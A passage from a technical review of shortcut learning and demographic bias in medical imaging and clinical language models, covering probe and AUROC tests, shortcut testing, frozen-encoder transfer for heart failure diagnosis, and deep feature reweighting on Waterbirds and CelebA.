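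Another test measures how well the model's disease scores, rather than its features, separate groups such as men and women. An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't show that the model uses sex, though. Suppose 40% of the men and 20% of the women in a test set have a disease, and a perfect model gives a score of 1 to everyone who has it and 0 to everyone else. A random man scores higher than a random woman with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and they tie with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. Counting ties as half, the disease score predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.60, even though the model responds only to the disease.

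Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes this effect. Researchers usually compare the true positive rate (the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of patients without it whom the model flags). Glocker and colleagues compared these rates using the same decision threshold for everyone. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of scans from a Boston hospital, the model wrongly labeled 25% of scans from Black patients and 19% of those from White patients as "no finding", an error that can leave a patient undiagnosed.

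Most of that gap came from the make-up of the test set. When the researchers resampled it so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rate of disease, the figures became 21% and 20%. A gap remained for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, after resampling, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race here, and they point out that wrong labels could also produce such a gap.

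They also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It encoded race much more strongly than the ordinary disease model, with a race AUROC about 0.17 higher, but it was no better at detecting disease. The main directions in which its features varied with race were also largely separate from the direction in which they varied with disease. This suggests that race helped little in detecting disease, although plots of a few main directions could miss a weak dependence.

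Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*. They fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to the frozen features of nine public encoders. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the finding.

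Equal AUROCs with unequal error rates don't show whether a model uses race. A model could use race to add a fixed amount to the score of every patient in one group. The ranking within the group would stay the same and so would its AUROC, but more of its members would cross the threshold. A model that doesn't use race can also have unequal error rates, because differences in age or disease severity shift scores too. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with a randomly initialised encoder, so it doesn't depend on an encoder that has learned to represent race. The last layer could still have used race, since random features carry some information about it.

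### Testing on data without the skew

Glocker and colleagues' resampling is one version of a more general test. Researchers evaluate the same model, without retraining it, on data in which the attribute is no longer correlated with the label, or is correlated with the opposite label. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the attribute or on something correlated with it. The test works well on Waterbirds, where researchers could paste any bird onto any background.

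This isn't possible with patients, and resampling can balance only recorded attributes. It can match groups on age but not on unrecorded differences in severity, and it can't correct labels that are wrong more often for one group. It may also reuse a small number of people many times. Glocker and colleagues used a CheXpert test set in which only 312 of the 38,240 scans were from Black patients and labelled "no finding".

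Often no suitable test set exists. Delzer and Bender warn that validation and test data tend to have the same skew as the training data, which hides a shortcut. Even a clear fall in accuracy is ambiguous if the attribute is a real risk factor, because a model that properly uses age, for example, will lose some accuracy on data where age no longer predicts disease.

### Changing the input, and heatmaps

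Changing only the attribute gives more direct evidence, and this is easy to do with text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) made copies of hospital stay summaries that differed only in whether they described the patient as African-American or white. Any systematic difference between a language model's answers to the two copies must come from that description.

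Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model's output could depend on other traces of race in the note even if it doesn't depend on the word itself. In another part of the study, only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race, yet a single internal feature predicted the patient's race with an AUROC of 0.63 in a smaller language model and 0.72 in a larger one.

With images, researchers need a generative model to make the change. Delzer and Bender describe methods that construct a minimally altered image on which the classifier changes its answer. If changing the answer from "dark hair" to "blond" also required a more feminine jaw, that would be good evidence that the classifier uses gender. It is hard to make sure that the generator changes only what it should. An edit meant to alter the apparent sex of a chest X-ray might also alter the apparent size of the heart, which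 matters for diagnosis. Race would be even harder to edit in isolation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that information about it is spread widely across the image.

An activation map, or heatmap, shows how much each region of an image contributed to a model's prediction. Researchers can make one from a trained model and a single image, without altering the image. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show such maps for a model that detects melanoma, and interpret them as evidence that it relies heavily on skin tone. But a heatmap shows only where the relevant information is. If it highlights the skin around a mole, the model may be responding to the skin's colour, its texture or the edge of the mole.

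Heatmaps are most useful when a shortcut occupies a distinct part of the image, such as a copyright tag in a corner. Gichoya and colleagues found no region of an X-ray that consistently mattered for predicting race, and the AUROC was still at least 0.67 after they covered the regions the heatmaps highlighted. Delzer and Bender tried a method that groups heatmaps from many images to find distinct decision strategies. It worked poorly with complex features and very small minority groups, and sensitive attributes often involve both. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) also uses maps from a whole dataset and describes the resulting evidence as correlational.

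### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed changing how strongly a model encodes the attribute and checking whether its unfairness changes too. Their main example is a network that detects pleural effusion in chest X-rays, with age as the sensitive attribute. The test has five steps:

1. Attach a second head to the encoder and train it to predict the patient's age. The encoder then learns from two gradients, g(disease) + λ g(age). A positive λ makes it encode age more strongly, a negative λ removes information about age, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.
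2. Train 125 networks, using 25 values of λ and five random seeds for each.
3. Freeze each encoder and fit a linear probe for age. The probe's average error, in years, measures the encoding. Guessing the mean age every time gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gets this down to 6.4.
4. Measure how far the true and false positive rates vary with age. Brown and colleagues fit one logistic regression of the model's yes-or-no answers on age among patients with effusion and another among patients without it, then average the absolute slopes. A slope of 0.01 per year corresponds to a change of about 10% per decade, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.
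5. Discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and compute the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks which encode age less are fairer, and Brown and colleagues treat this as the signature of a shortcut.

In the original data, patients with effusion were on average only about three years older than the others, and the correlation was −0.22 (p = 0.016). The researchers dropped some of the older patients without effusion and some of the younger patients with it, which widened the age difference to 11.2 years and strengthened the correlation to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was 0.12 and no longer significant.

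These altered datasets also provide the best evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose age probes had errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so all encoded age about equally well. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age among the networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% among those trained on the biased data.

The test also found that a model for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is positive here because a higher score on the race probe means more encoding. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

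In a set of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The model encoded age and missed acne much more often in older patients, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was only −0.18 (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't seem to be the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in some groups or that the labels may be less reliable. They may be right, but −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, and the two p-values fall on either side of 0.05. Each data point is a trained network, so training more networks would make a correlation of this size significant.

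Brown and colleagues say the method detects whether a shortcut is present in a training set-up but doesn't measure how strong it is. The method fails if varying λ doesn't reliably change the encoding, and it can mislead if some groups are too small for their error rates to be accurate. It also requires retraining the encoder many times, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it.

### When the attribute is a real risk factor

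Brown and colleagues chose age because it makes the problem difficult. Many diseases become more common with age. A doctor would take that into account, and a good model may too.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and looks the same on an X-ray at any age. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of disease are 1 to 4 for an older patient and 1 to 19 for a younger one. If both patients' images contain a faint shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, multiplying the odds by four gives the older patient a 50% probability of disease and the younger patient 17%. With a threshold of 40%, the model flags only the older patient. It will raise more false alarms among older patients and miss more disease among younger ones, so it will look unfair in step 4 of the test, even though its use of age follows the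 rules of probability.

For this reason Brown and colleagues redefine a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they leave it to the user to decide what "considerably" means. In the dataset with the widened age gap, removing information about age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced accuracy. Whether that accuracy was worth keeping depends partly on where the model will be used. The researchers had created most of the age gap themselves, so relying on it wouldn't help at a real hospital.

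A model can also give too much weight to a legitimate predictor. If it relies on a patient's age when the image contains clearer evidence, it will do worst on unusual patients, such as a young person with a disease that mostly affects old people. Brown and colleagues call this stereotyping. The simpler tests cannot distinguish stereotyping from a sensible use of age, because the predictions depend on age in both cases.

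The right standard also depends on the question the model has to answer. Ahsan and Wallace asked language models whether a patient's notes contained evidence of particular conditions, including high blood pressure in pregnancy. That condition is more common among Black patients, which could matter when estimating risk. They argue that this difference is irrelevant to their task, which is to report what the individual patient's history shows. They also reject demographic parity as a general goal for medicine. It requires a model to flag every group at the same rate, which could make the model ignore clinical features associated with race. Brown and colleagues think that demographic parity may be appropriate where an attribute has no known link to the disease or is a social construct, since any use of the attribute is then likely to be a shortcut.

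### Results for foundation models and language models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, often by freezing the encoder and fitting a new head. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the encoding and use of patient characteristics in six of these models, with 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. To measure use, they removed the part of the features that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, refitted the disease classifier, and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

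How accurately a probe identified an attribute was a poor guide to how much disease AUROCs fell when the attribute was removed. A probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing sex lowered disease AUROCs by less than 0.001 on average. For race, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. A history of heart failure was harder to identify, with a probe AUROC of 0.77, but removing it lowered disease AUROCs by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 attributes. Removing age lowered them by 0.012. The strength of an attribute's association with each finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these drops.

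The result is limited evidence about whether the original classifier used the attribute, because Kim and colleagues refitted the classifier and so measured whether it needs the attribute. In CelebA, for example, a classifier refitted without gender could be just as accurate on average by using hair colour alone, even if the original relied on gender heavily. The removal was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still predict sex and race from the altered features with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

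Askari and Golnari made a similar intervention and looked at error rates. They erased linearly readable sex, race and age together from the features of two foundation models, then trained small nonlinear heads to detect disease in CheXpert. Before the erasure, heads on BiomedCLIP wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group, with a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO. AUROC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. This is good evidence that the heads were using demographic information, probably age, although erasing all three attributes at once doesn't isolate the effect of age. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed with BiomedCLIP, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

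Kim and colleagues had found that removing age and two heart conditions did not narrow the differences in AUROC between age groups. The two results can both be right, because shifting all of a group's scores by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC.

Language models, too, can encode much more information about an attribute than they use. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B, an open model, predicts the survey answers of different American demographic groups. A probe on one small component of the network came 21–31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions. But replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Using the attribute would have been correct here, since the task was to predict what each group thinks.

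Other experiments find that an attribute is easiest to detect in the same part of the network where it most affects the output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording. It then copied the internal values from one prompt into the processing of the other, a technique called activation patching. Copying changed the output most in the early layers, and a probe also read the wording best in an early layer.

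In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, Ahsan and Wallace amplified a feature that was active when a note described a patient as African-American. The share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so a model's stated reasons are not a reliable test of whether it uses a sensitive attribute.

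There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The feature was also active on words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration", so amplifying it may have introduced those associations along with race. Artificially strong signals can also have effects that natural ones don't. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), copying the internal values for "male" into a language model changed the gender of the patients it invented only when those values were at least doubled.

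## Learning features on unbiased data, then fitting the last layer on biased data

An encoder trained on a task unrelated to a sensitive attribute should hold little information about that attribute. The last layer can only use what the encoder passes to it, so it could then learn from biased data without absorbing much of the bias. Jabbour and colleagues based a remedy for chest X-ray models on this assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues do the reverse, learning features on biased data and retraining the last layer on balanced data.

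The idea comes from how doctors work. A doctor looks for fluid in the lungs when considering either pneumonia or heart failure, so a network that learned to detect such signs for one diagnosis might reuse them for the other.

### The two steps

The method needs labels for two tasks. The source task is a diagnosis that doesn't correlate with the attribute in the available data. The target task is the diagnosis of interest, which does. Write e(x; θ) for the encoder with weights θ, and f(·; w) for the last layer, whose weights w now include the constant. The first step is ordinary training of the whole network on the source labels:

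(θ*, w_source) = argmin over θ and w of Σᵢ ℓ(f(e(xᵢ; θ); w), y_source,ᵢ)

Here "argmin" means the weights that make the sum smallest. The second step keeps θ*, discards w_source and fits a new last layer to the target labels:

w_target = argmin over w of Σᵢ ℓ(f(e(xᵢ; θ*); w), y_target,ᵢ)

The final classifier is f(e(x; θ*); w_target).

Neither step uses attribute labels, and the second doesn't require knowing how skewed the target data are. The second step also uses the trained encoder but not the source X-rays, which helps when hospitals can't share images. But someone has to establish that the source task is unbiased, which requires knowing the attribute.

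The earlier two-feature example gives an idea of how clean the encoder must be. There the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and supplied about 96% of the score. If the encoder makes a perfectly correlated shortcut k times as large as the core feature, the same calculation gives the shortcut a share of

k² / (1 + k²).

This is 50% for k = 1 and only 4% for k = 0.2. A frozen encoder can therefore encode a little information about the attribute and still work, as long as it represents the signs of the target disease more strongly. The formula also implies that an encoder can fail because it represents those signs too weakly, since k is then large even if the encoder holds very little information about the attribute.

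### The heart failure study

Jabbour and colleagues tested the method on 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure in one large hospital in 2017 and 2018. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays and rated how likely each diagnosis was. The source task was diagnosing pneumonia, and the target task was diagnosing heart failure. They used DenseNet-121, a standard image network with 1,024 final features.

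The five attributes were age (63 or over), sex, obesity (a body-mass index of at least 30), race (Black or not) and the presence of a pacemaker. Networks trained to predict them from the X-rays reached AUROCs of 0.97 for pacemakers, 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity, 0.72 for age and 0.66 for race. The result for race is far below the 0.94 or more that Gichoya and colleagues later reported from much larger datasets. Only 9% of the patients in this cohort were Black, so the network had few Black patients to learn from.

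To create a shortcut, the researchers selected training patients so that the attribute always matched the heart failure label. They selected the validation data the same way and used it to choose the learning rate and momentum, so model selection could not reveal the shortcut. In the test set of 111 patients, heart failure was uncorrelated with all five attributes.

This selection left small training sets. The one skewed by sex had 479 patients, about 62 with heart failure, and the one skewed by race had 679, only about seven with heart failure. For comparison, the researchers drew unskewed training sets of similar size.

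Skewing the training data by sex lowered the AUROC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. The researchers repeated the experiment on the public collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with pneumonia as the target because neither has a heart failure label. Skew by sex lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. In the hospital cohort, skew by obesity or race also significantly lowered the AUROC. Skew by pacemaker did not measurably lower it, and the drop under age skew could have been due to chance (p = 0.20).

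In the paper's best-known result, the two-step method raised the AUROC from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92) when the training data were skewed by age. The intervals overlap slightly, but both models were tested on the same patients, and the improvement was significant in paired comparisons for age and for each of the other four attributes.

### Where the improvement comes from

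Besides freezing the two-step model's encoder, Jabbour and colleagues trained the model on the 14 labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert before the source task. This gave it another advantage over the ordinary model, which started from ImageNet photographs. Two intermediate versions help separate the two effects. The table gives the AUROC for heart failure under each kind of skew.

| What the researchers trained on the skewed data | Age | Sex | Obesity | Race | Pacemaker |
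|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, starting from ImageNet | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All layers, starting from public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Last layer, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last layer, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Under age skew, the 18-point gain divides fairly evenly: 5 points from pretraining on X-rays, 7 from freezing the encoder and 6 from the pneumonia task. For obesity, freezing contributed most, with 13 of 23 points. But under sex skew, 12 of the 14 points came from X-ray pretraining, before the researchers froze anything. The pattern is similar for race and pacemakers. Most of these estimates have an uncertainty of about ten points either way, so the smaller steps may be noise. (The 0.59 for ordinary training under sex skew also differs from the 0.66 in the earlier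 comparison, although the set-ups seem to be the same.)

The researchers also measured how well each model's heart failure score separated patients by attribute. Since heart failure and the attributes were uncorrelated in the test set, a perfect heart failure model would score 0.5. Ordinary training gave 0.81 for age, 0.92 for sex and 0.81 for obesity. The two-step method lowered these to 0.73, 0.84 and 0.75, still well above 0.5. When the data was skewed by sex, the two-step model's predictions separated men from women better than they separated patients with and without heart failure.

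The pneumonia task may even have made the frozen model's predictions slightly better at separating the sexes, since the AUROC was lower without it, at 0.79. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, but the results show no sign that the curated task removed information about sex.

To test whether the order of the steps matters, Jabbour and colleagues also trained one network on pneumonia and heart failure together, with a shared encoder and two last layers. It scored 0.76 under age skew, 0.65 under sex skew and 0.70 under obesity skew, each 0.08 below the two-step method. The two approaches scored about the same for race and pacemakers. The lower scores fit the assumption behind the two-step method, because in joint training the biased labels also shape the encoder, and nothing stops it from learning some features for one task and shortcut features for the other.

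The researchers then retrained the last layer on the skewed data along with the one, two or three blocks of layers before it. Performance generally fell as they retrained more of the network, though for some attributes, retraining all of it did better than retraining three blocks. They suspect that the full network needed more time to fit the skewed data, and that longer training would have let it learn more of the shortcut.

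### When the source task is biased too

Selecting patients by attribute changes who is in the training set, which makes it hard to compare different amounts of skew. For their remaining experiments, Jabbour and colleagues used an artificial shortcut that they could add to any image. They blurred each X-ray slightly with a Gaussian filter whose strength depended on the label. They used three pairs of strengths, which a network could tell apart with AUROCs of 0.73 (difficult), 0.85 (moderate) and 0.98 (easy).

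When the filter matched the heart failure label perfectly in training, the models reached these AUROCs for heart failure:

| What the researchers trained on the skewed data | Difficult | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, starting from ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| All layers, starting from public X-rays | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Last layer, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
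| Last layer, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model trained without the skew scored 0.82. The two-step method therefore recovered all of the performance that ordinary training lost to the difficult shortcut, about three quarters of what it lost to the moderate one, and a little over half of what it lost to the easy one. For the difficult shortcut, pretraining on X-rays and then retraining every layer did just as well, so freezing the encoder was unnecessary. Sex is about as easy to read from an X-ray as the easy filter, the shortcut for which the method recovered the smallest share of the loss.

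In these runs the filter was unrelated to pneumonia. To test how much that mattered, the researchers varied the correlation between the filter and pneumonia from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while keeping heart failure perfectly correlated with the filter. With the moderate and easy shortcuts, the method still beat both versions that used only the public X-rays when the correlation was small. As the correlation approached −1 or 1, this advantage disappeared and the method's performance fell close to that of ordinary training. With the difficult shortcut, the correlation made little difference, and using the pneumonia task never outperformed retraining all layers on public X-rays.

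A strong negative correlation does as much harm as a positive one. If one filter appears only when pneumonia is absent, detecting it still helps the encoder predict the label, and the new last layer only has to reverse the sign of a weight.

Mild bias in the source task is therefore tolerable, which may be why pretraining on public X-rays helped at all. Jabbour and colleagues found that almost all of the 14 labels in those collections correlated with age, but no correlation exceeded 0.24.

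### Does the encoder leave the attribute out?

The results for sex suggest that an encoder can encode information about an attribute that would hardly have helped with its training task. No label in the public collections had a correlation with sex larger than 0.07, yet a last layer fitted to that encoder under sex skew still produced predictions that correlated with sex. Glocker and colleagues' probes could also predict race from the features of an ImageNet network, and even from those of an untrained one.

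Newer encoders contain more of this information. Askari and Golnari fitted linear classifiers to three frozen encoders and identified sex in CheXpert with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00. The 0.98 came from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear layer on a frozen X-ray encoder identified sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists. The encoder had learned by self-supervision, which doesn't need diagnostic labels.

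Broad pretraining may also produce features that vary more with sensitive attributes than training to detect disease does. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared the features of a chest X-ray foundation model with those of an ordinary disease model trained on CheXpert. The foundation model's features differed more between men and women, and between racial groups.

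These findings also cast doubt on one of the explanations Jabbour and colleagues give for their success, that the last layer has enough capacity to learn the diagnosis but not enough to overfit to the bias. A linear layer that can separate the sexes almost perfectly has enough capacity to use sex as a shortcut. More likely, the source task made the signs of disease large relative to the attribute, which corresponds to a small k in the formula above.

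Whether a last layer uses information in the encoder's features depends heavily on the data used to fit it. Kim and colleagues ranked 24 patient characteristics by how much the disease classifiers depended on them. Their six frozen encoders differed widely in design and pretraining, but the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation above 0.96 for every pair. Sex mattered little because it was only weakly associated with the disease labels. In the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues, sex predicted the label perfectly, so even a modest trace of it in the features was useful for predicting the label.

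This is a problem for any method that relies on the encoder to stop a last layer fitted on biased data from using the sensitive attribute. It doesn't rule out such a method, because Kim and colleagues didn't include an encoder trained on a source task chosen to be unrelated to an attribute.

The two diseases must also share features. Pneumonia and heart failure share only some, since pneumonia often appears as a change in texture and heart failure as a change in structure, such as an enlarged heart. The transfer still worked, but the test was favourable. All the patients had respiratory failure, and pneumonia and heart failure are two of its most common causes, so a network that learned to recognise one may have learned something about ruling out the other. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs of diagnoses may share fewer features.

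They also tested each attribute separately. Real data can be skewed by age, sex and treatment at once, and a source task that is unbiased for one attribute may be biased for another. Nobody can check this for attributes the hospital didn't record.

### Later work on the same idea

The closest test outside medicine uses very broad pretraining in place of the curated source task. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) froze 18 pretrained image networks and fitted a linear layer to each on the biased Waterbirds training set, without balancing the data or using group labels in training.

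Freezing alone helped little. With ResNet-50, a mid-sized network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 69.7%, slightly below the 72.6% quoted for ordinary training of the whole network. Average accuracy fell much further, from 97.3% to 85.1%. Larger networks of the same type did no better. The best result was 90.1%, marginally above the 89.2% quoted for a ResNet-50 trained with group labels. It came from ViT-H-14, a very large network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs with hashtags and then on ImageNet.

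The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two networks differ greatly in size and pretraining. Mehta and colleagues also chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, whereas Jabbour and colleagues had only skewed validation data. Still, the result supports the view that the strength of the core feature matters more than the absence of the shortcut. The second round of pretraining, on ImageNet, raised ViT-H-14 from 82.1% to 90.1%. ImageNet has many categories of birds, so this round probably made the birds easier to tell apart, and it is unlikely to have removed information about backgrounds.

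Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, are more sceptical about pretraining. They argue that it helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't correct biases in the data used for fine-tuning. In one experiment they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint's colour correlated with the label in training but not in testing. Pretrained networks did hardly any better on the test photographs than networks trained from scratch with similar accuracy on the original data.

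They support the argument with a theorem about logistic regression. If the training inputs vary only within some subspace, and no weights fit the labels so well that the loss can fall for ever, gradient descent from initial weights w₀ ends at

ŵ = w_data + P w₀.

The term w_data depends only on the training data, and P keeps only the part of w₀ orthogonal to the subspace. The starting weights therefore affect predictions only in directions that the training data don't cover.

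This seems to conflict with the large gains that Jabbour and colleagues got from pretraining on X-rays and retraining every layer. The perfect skew in their data probably explains the difference. In the set skewed by age, no younger patient had heart failure, so the model had to extrapolate to such patients at test time, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help with extrapolation. When the training data contain some exceptions, as real data usually do, pretraining alone should help less by their argument.

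The theorem doesn't set the same limit on a frozen encoder, because freezing changes the inputs to the logistic regression rather than its starting weights. The encoder can still make the core feature larger or smaller. However, its pretraining can introduce bias. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that such biases can persist even when the data for the new task are unbiased.

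A more recent method, from *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), keeps the unbiased first step but doesn't freeze the encoder. It first fine-tunes a "teacher" network on a small, carefully selected subset of the data without the shortcut, then trains a "student" network on the full biased dataset. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predict the diagnosis, and an extra loss term penalises the student when its predictions at any of these layers differ from the teacher's. The student can learn new features for the target disease, which a frozen encoder can't, while the penalty discourages it from becoming overconfident because of a shortcut.

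On chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans, this worked better than ordinary training and often about as well as training on unbiased data. Matching the teacher at intermediate layers worked better than matching only its final output. Boland and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts affecting the network well before its last layer. Their method needs some unbiased examples of the target disease, whereas Jabbour and colleagues needed them only for a related disease.

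## Training on biased data, then refitting the last layer on balanced data

The opposite remedy starts by training on the biased data. It assumes that this ordinary training produces an encoder that has learned both the core feature and the shortcut, and that the model fails on minority groups because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If so, keeping the encoder and fitting a new last layer to data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label should correct the model, even though e(x) still contains the attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues developed this idea into deep feature reweighting (DFR).

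### Evidence that the encoder learns the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the assumption by removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds images. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the dataset, then tested each network on complete images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Complete test images | Birds on grey |
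|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95%, as in the standard dataset | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land classified just 38.4% of its worst group correctly. That figure rose to 94% when the backgrounds were removed, 1.5 points below a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding what it had learned.

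The two-feature example shows how one set of weights can produce both results. Training without exceptions gave the score (1/26)c + (25/26)s, which has the wrong sign whenever the features conflict. Removing the shortcut sets s to 0 and leaves c/26, which is small but always has the right sign. The core feature then decides every case, even though it supplied only about 4% of the original score.

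Real networks seem to add the two contributions in much the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a network's score for each complete image, before it was converted to a probability, with the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the two partial scores closely approximated the full score. This favours changing only the last layer, because new weights can shrink one term and leave the other in place.

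The result also holds when the task is to name the background and the bird is the shortcut. A network trained on data with no exceptions to the pairing of bird and background scored 36.1% on its worst group with complete images and 92.7% with backgrounds alone. So, at least on this dataset, networks don't simply rely on backgrounds over birds.

The evidence from Waterbirds is weakened by starting from ImageNet weights, because the encoder may have been able to recognise birds before it saw the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by fitting a last layer to balanced data on top of an ImageNet encoder that had not trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for an encoder that had also trained on the biased images, so most of the ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet.

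CelebA provides better evidence that an encoder can learn the core feature from biased data. The ImageNet encoder alone gave 73.1%, and training it on the biased faces raised this to 88.3%. An encoder trained only on the biased faces, starting from random weights, reached 85.0%. (On Waterbirds a random start gave only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to train an encoder.) Another experiment trained a small network from scratch to classify coloured digits. When colour matched the label perfectly in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but refitting its last layer on balanced data raised this to 77.3%. The same network reached 94.5% when colour and label were unrelated in training, so after the biased training some of the information about the digits was missing or hard to extract.

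### The algorithm

DFR has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the encoder, and compute e(x) for a held-out set of examples with known groups. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set that comes with each benchmark.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
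4. Rescale each of the encoder's numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving a list zᵢ for each example. Then fit a new last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

   (w, b) = argmin Σᵢ ℓ(σ(w · zᵢ + b), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

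The last layer is refit with an L1 penalty because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it contains about 500 images, while ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers for each image, so many different weight vectors would fit the data perfectly. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes the least useful numbers from the prediction. It raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

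Averaging the weights across draws recovers some of the data that step 3 discards, because each draw includes different examples from the larger groups. The score is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the ten scores, and it leaves a single last layer. On CelebA, one draw gave 85%, the average of three gave 88.6%, and more draws added little.

The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on half of the held-out data, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all the held-out data. The encoder needs to process each image only once, and the refit then takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

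### The two-feature example after a balanced refit

A balanced set contains all four combinations of c and s in equal numbers. Since y = c, the margin is w₁ + 5w₂ when the two features agree and w₁ − 5w₂ when they conflict. The smallest-norm weights now have to satisfy two constraints:

w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). The case with c = +1 and s = −1, which previously scored −24/26, now scores 1, so the model classifies it correctly. The shortcut is still five times as large as the core feature, but its size is no longer an advantage, because any weight on s raises the margin of the cases where the features agree and lowers the margin of the conflicting cases by the same amount.

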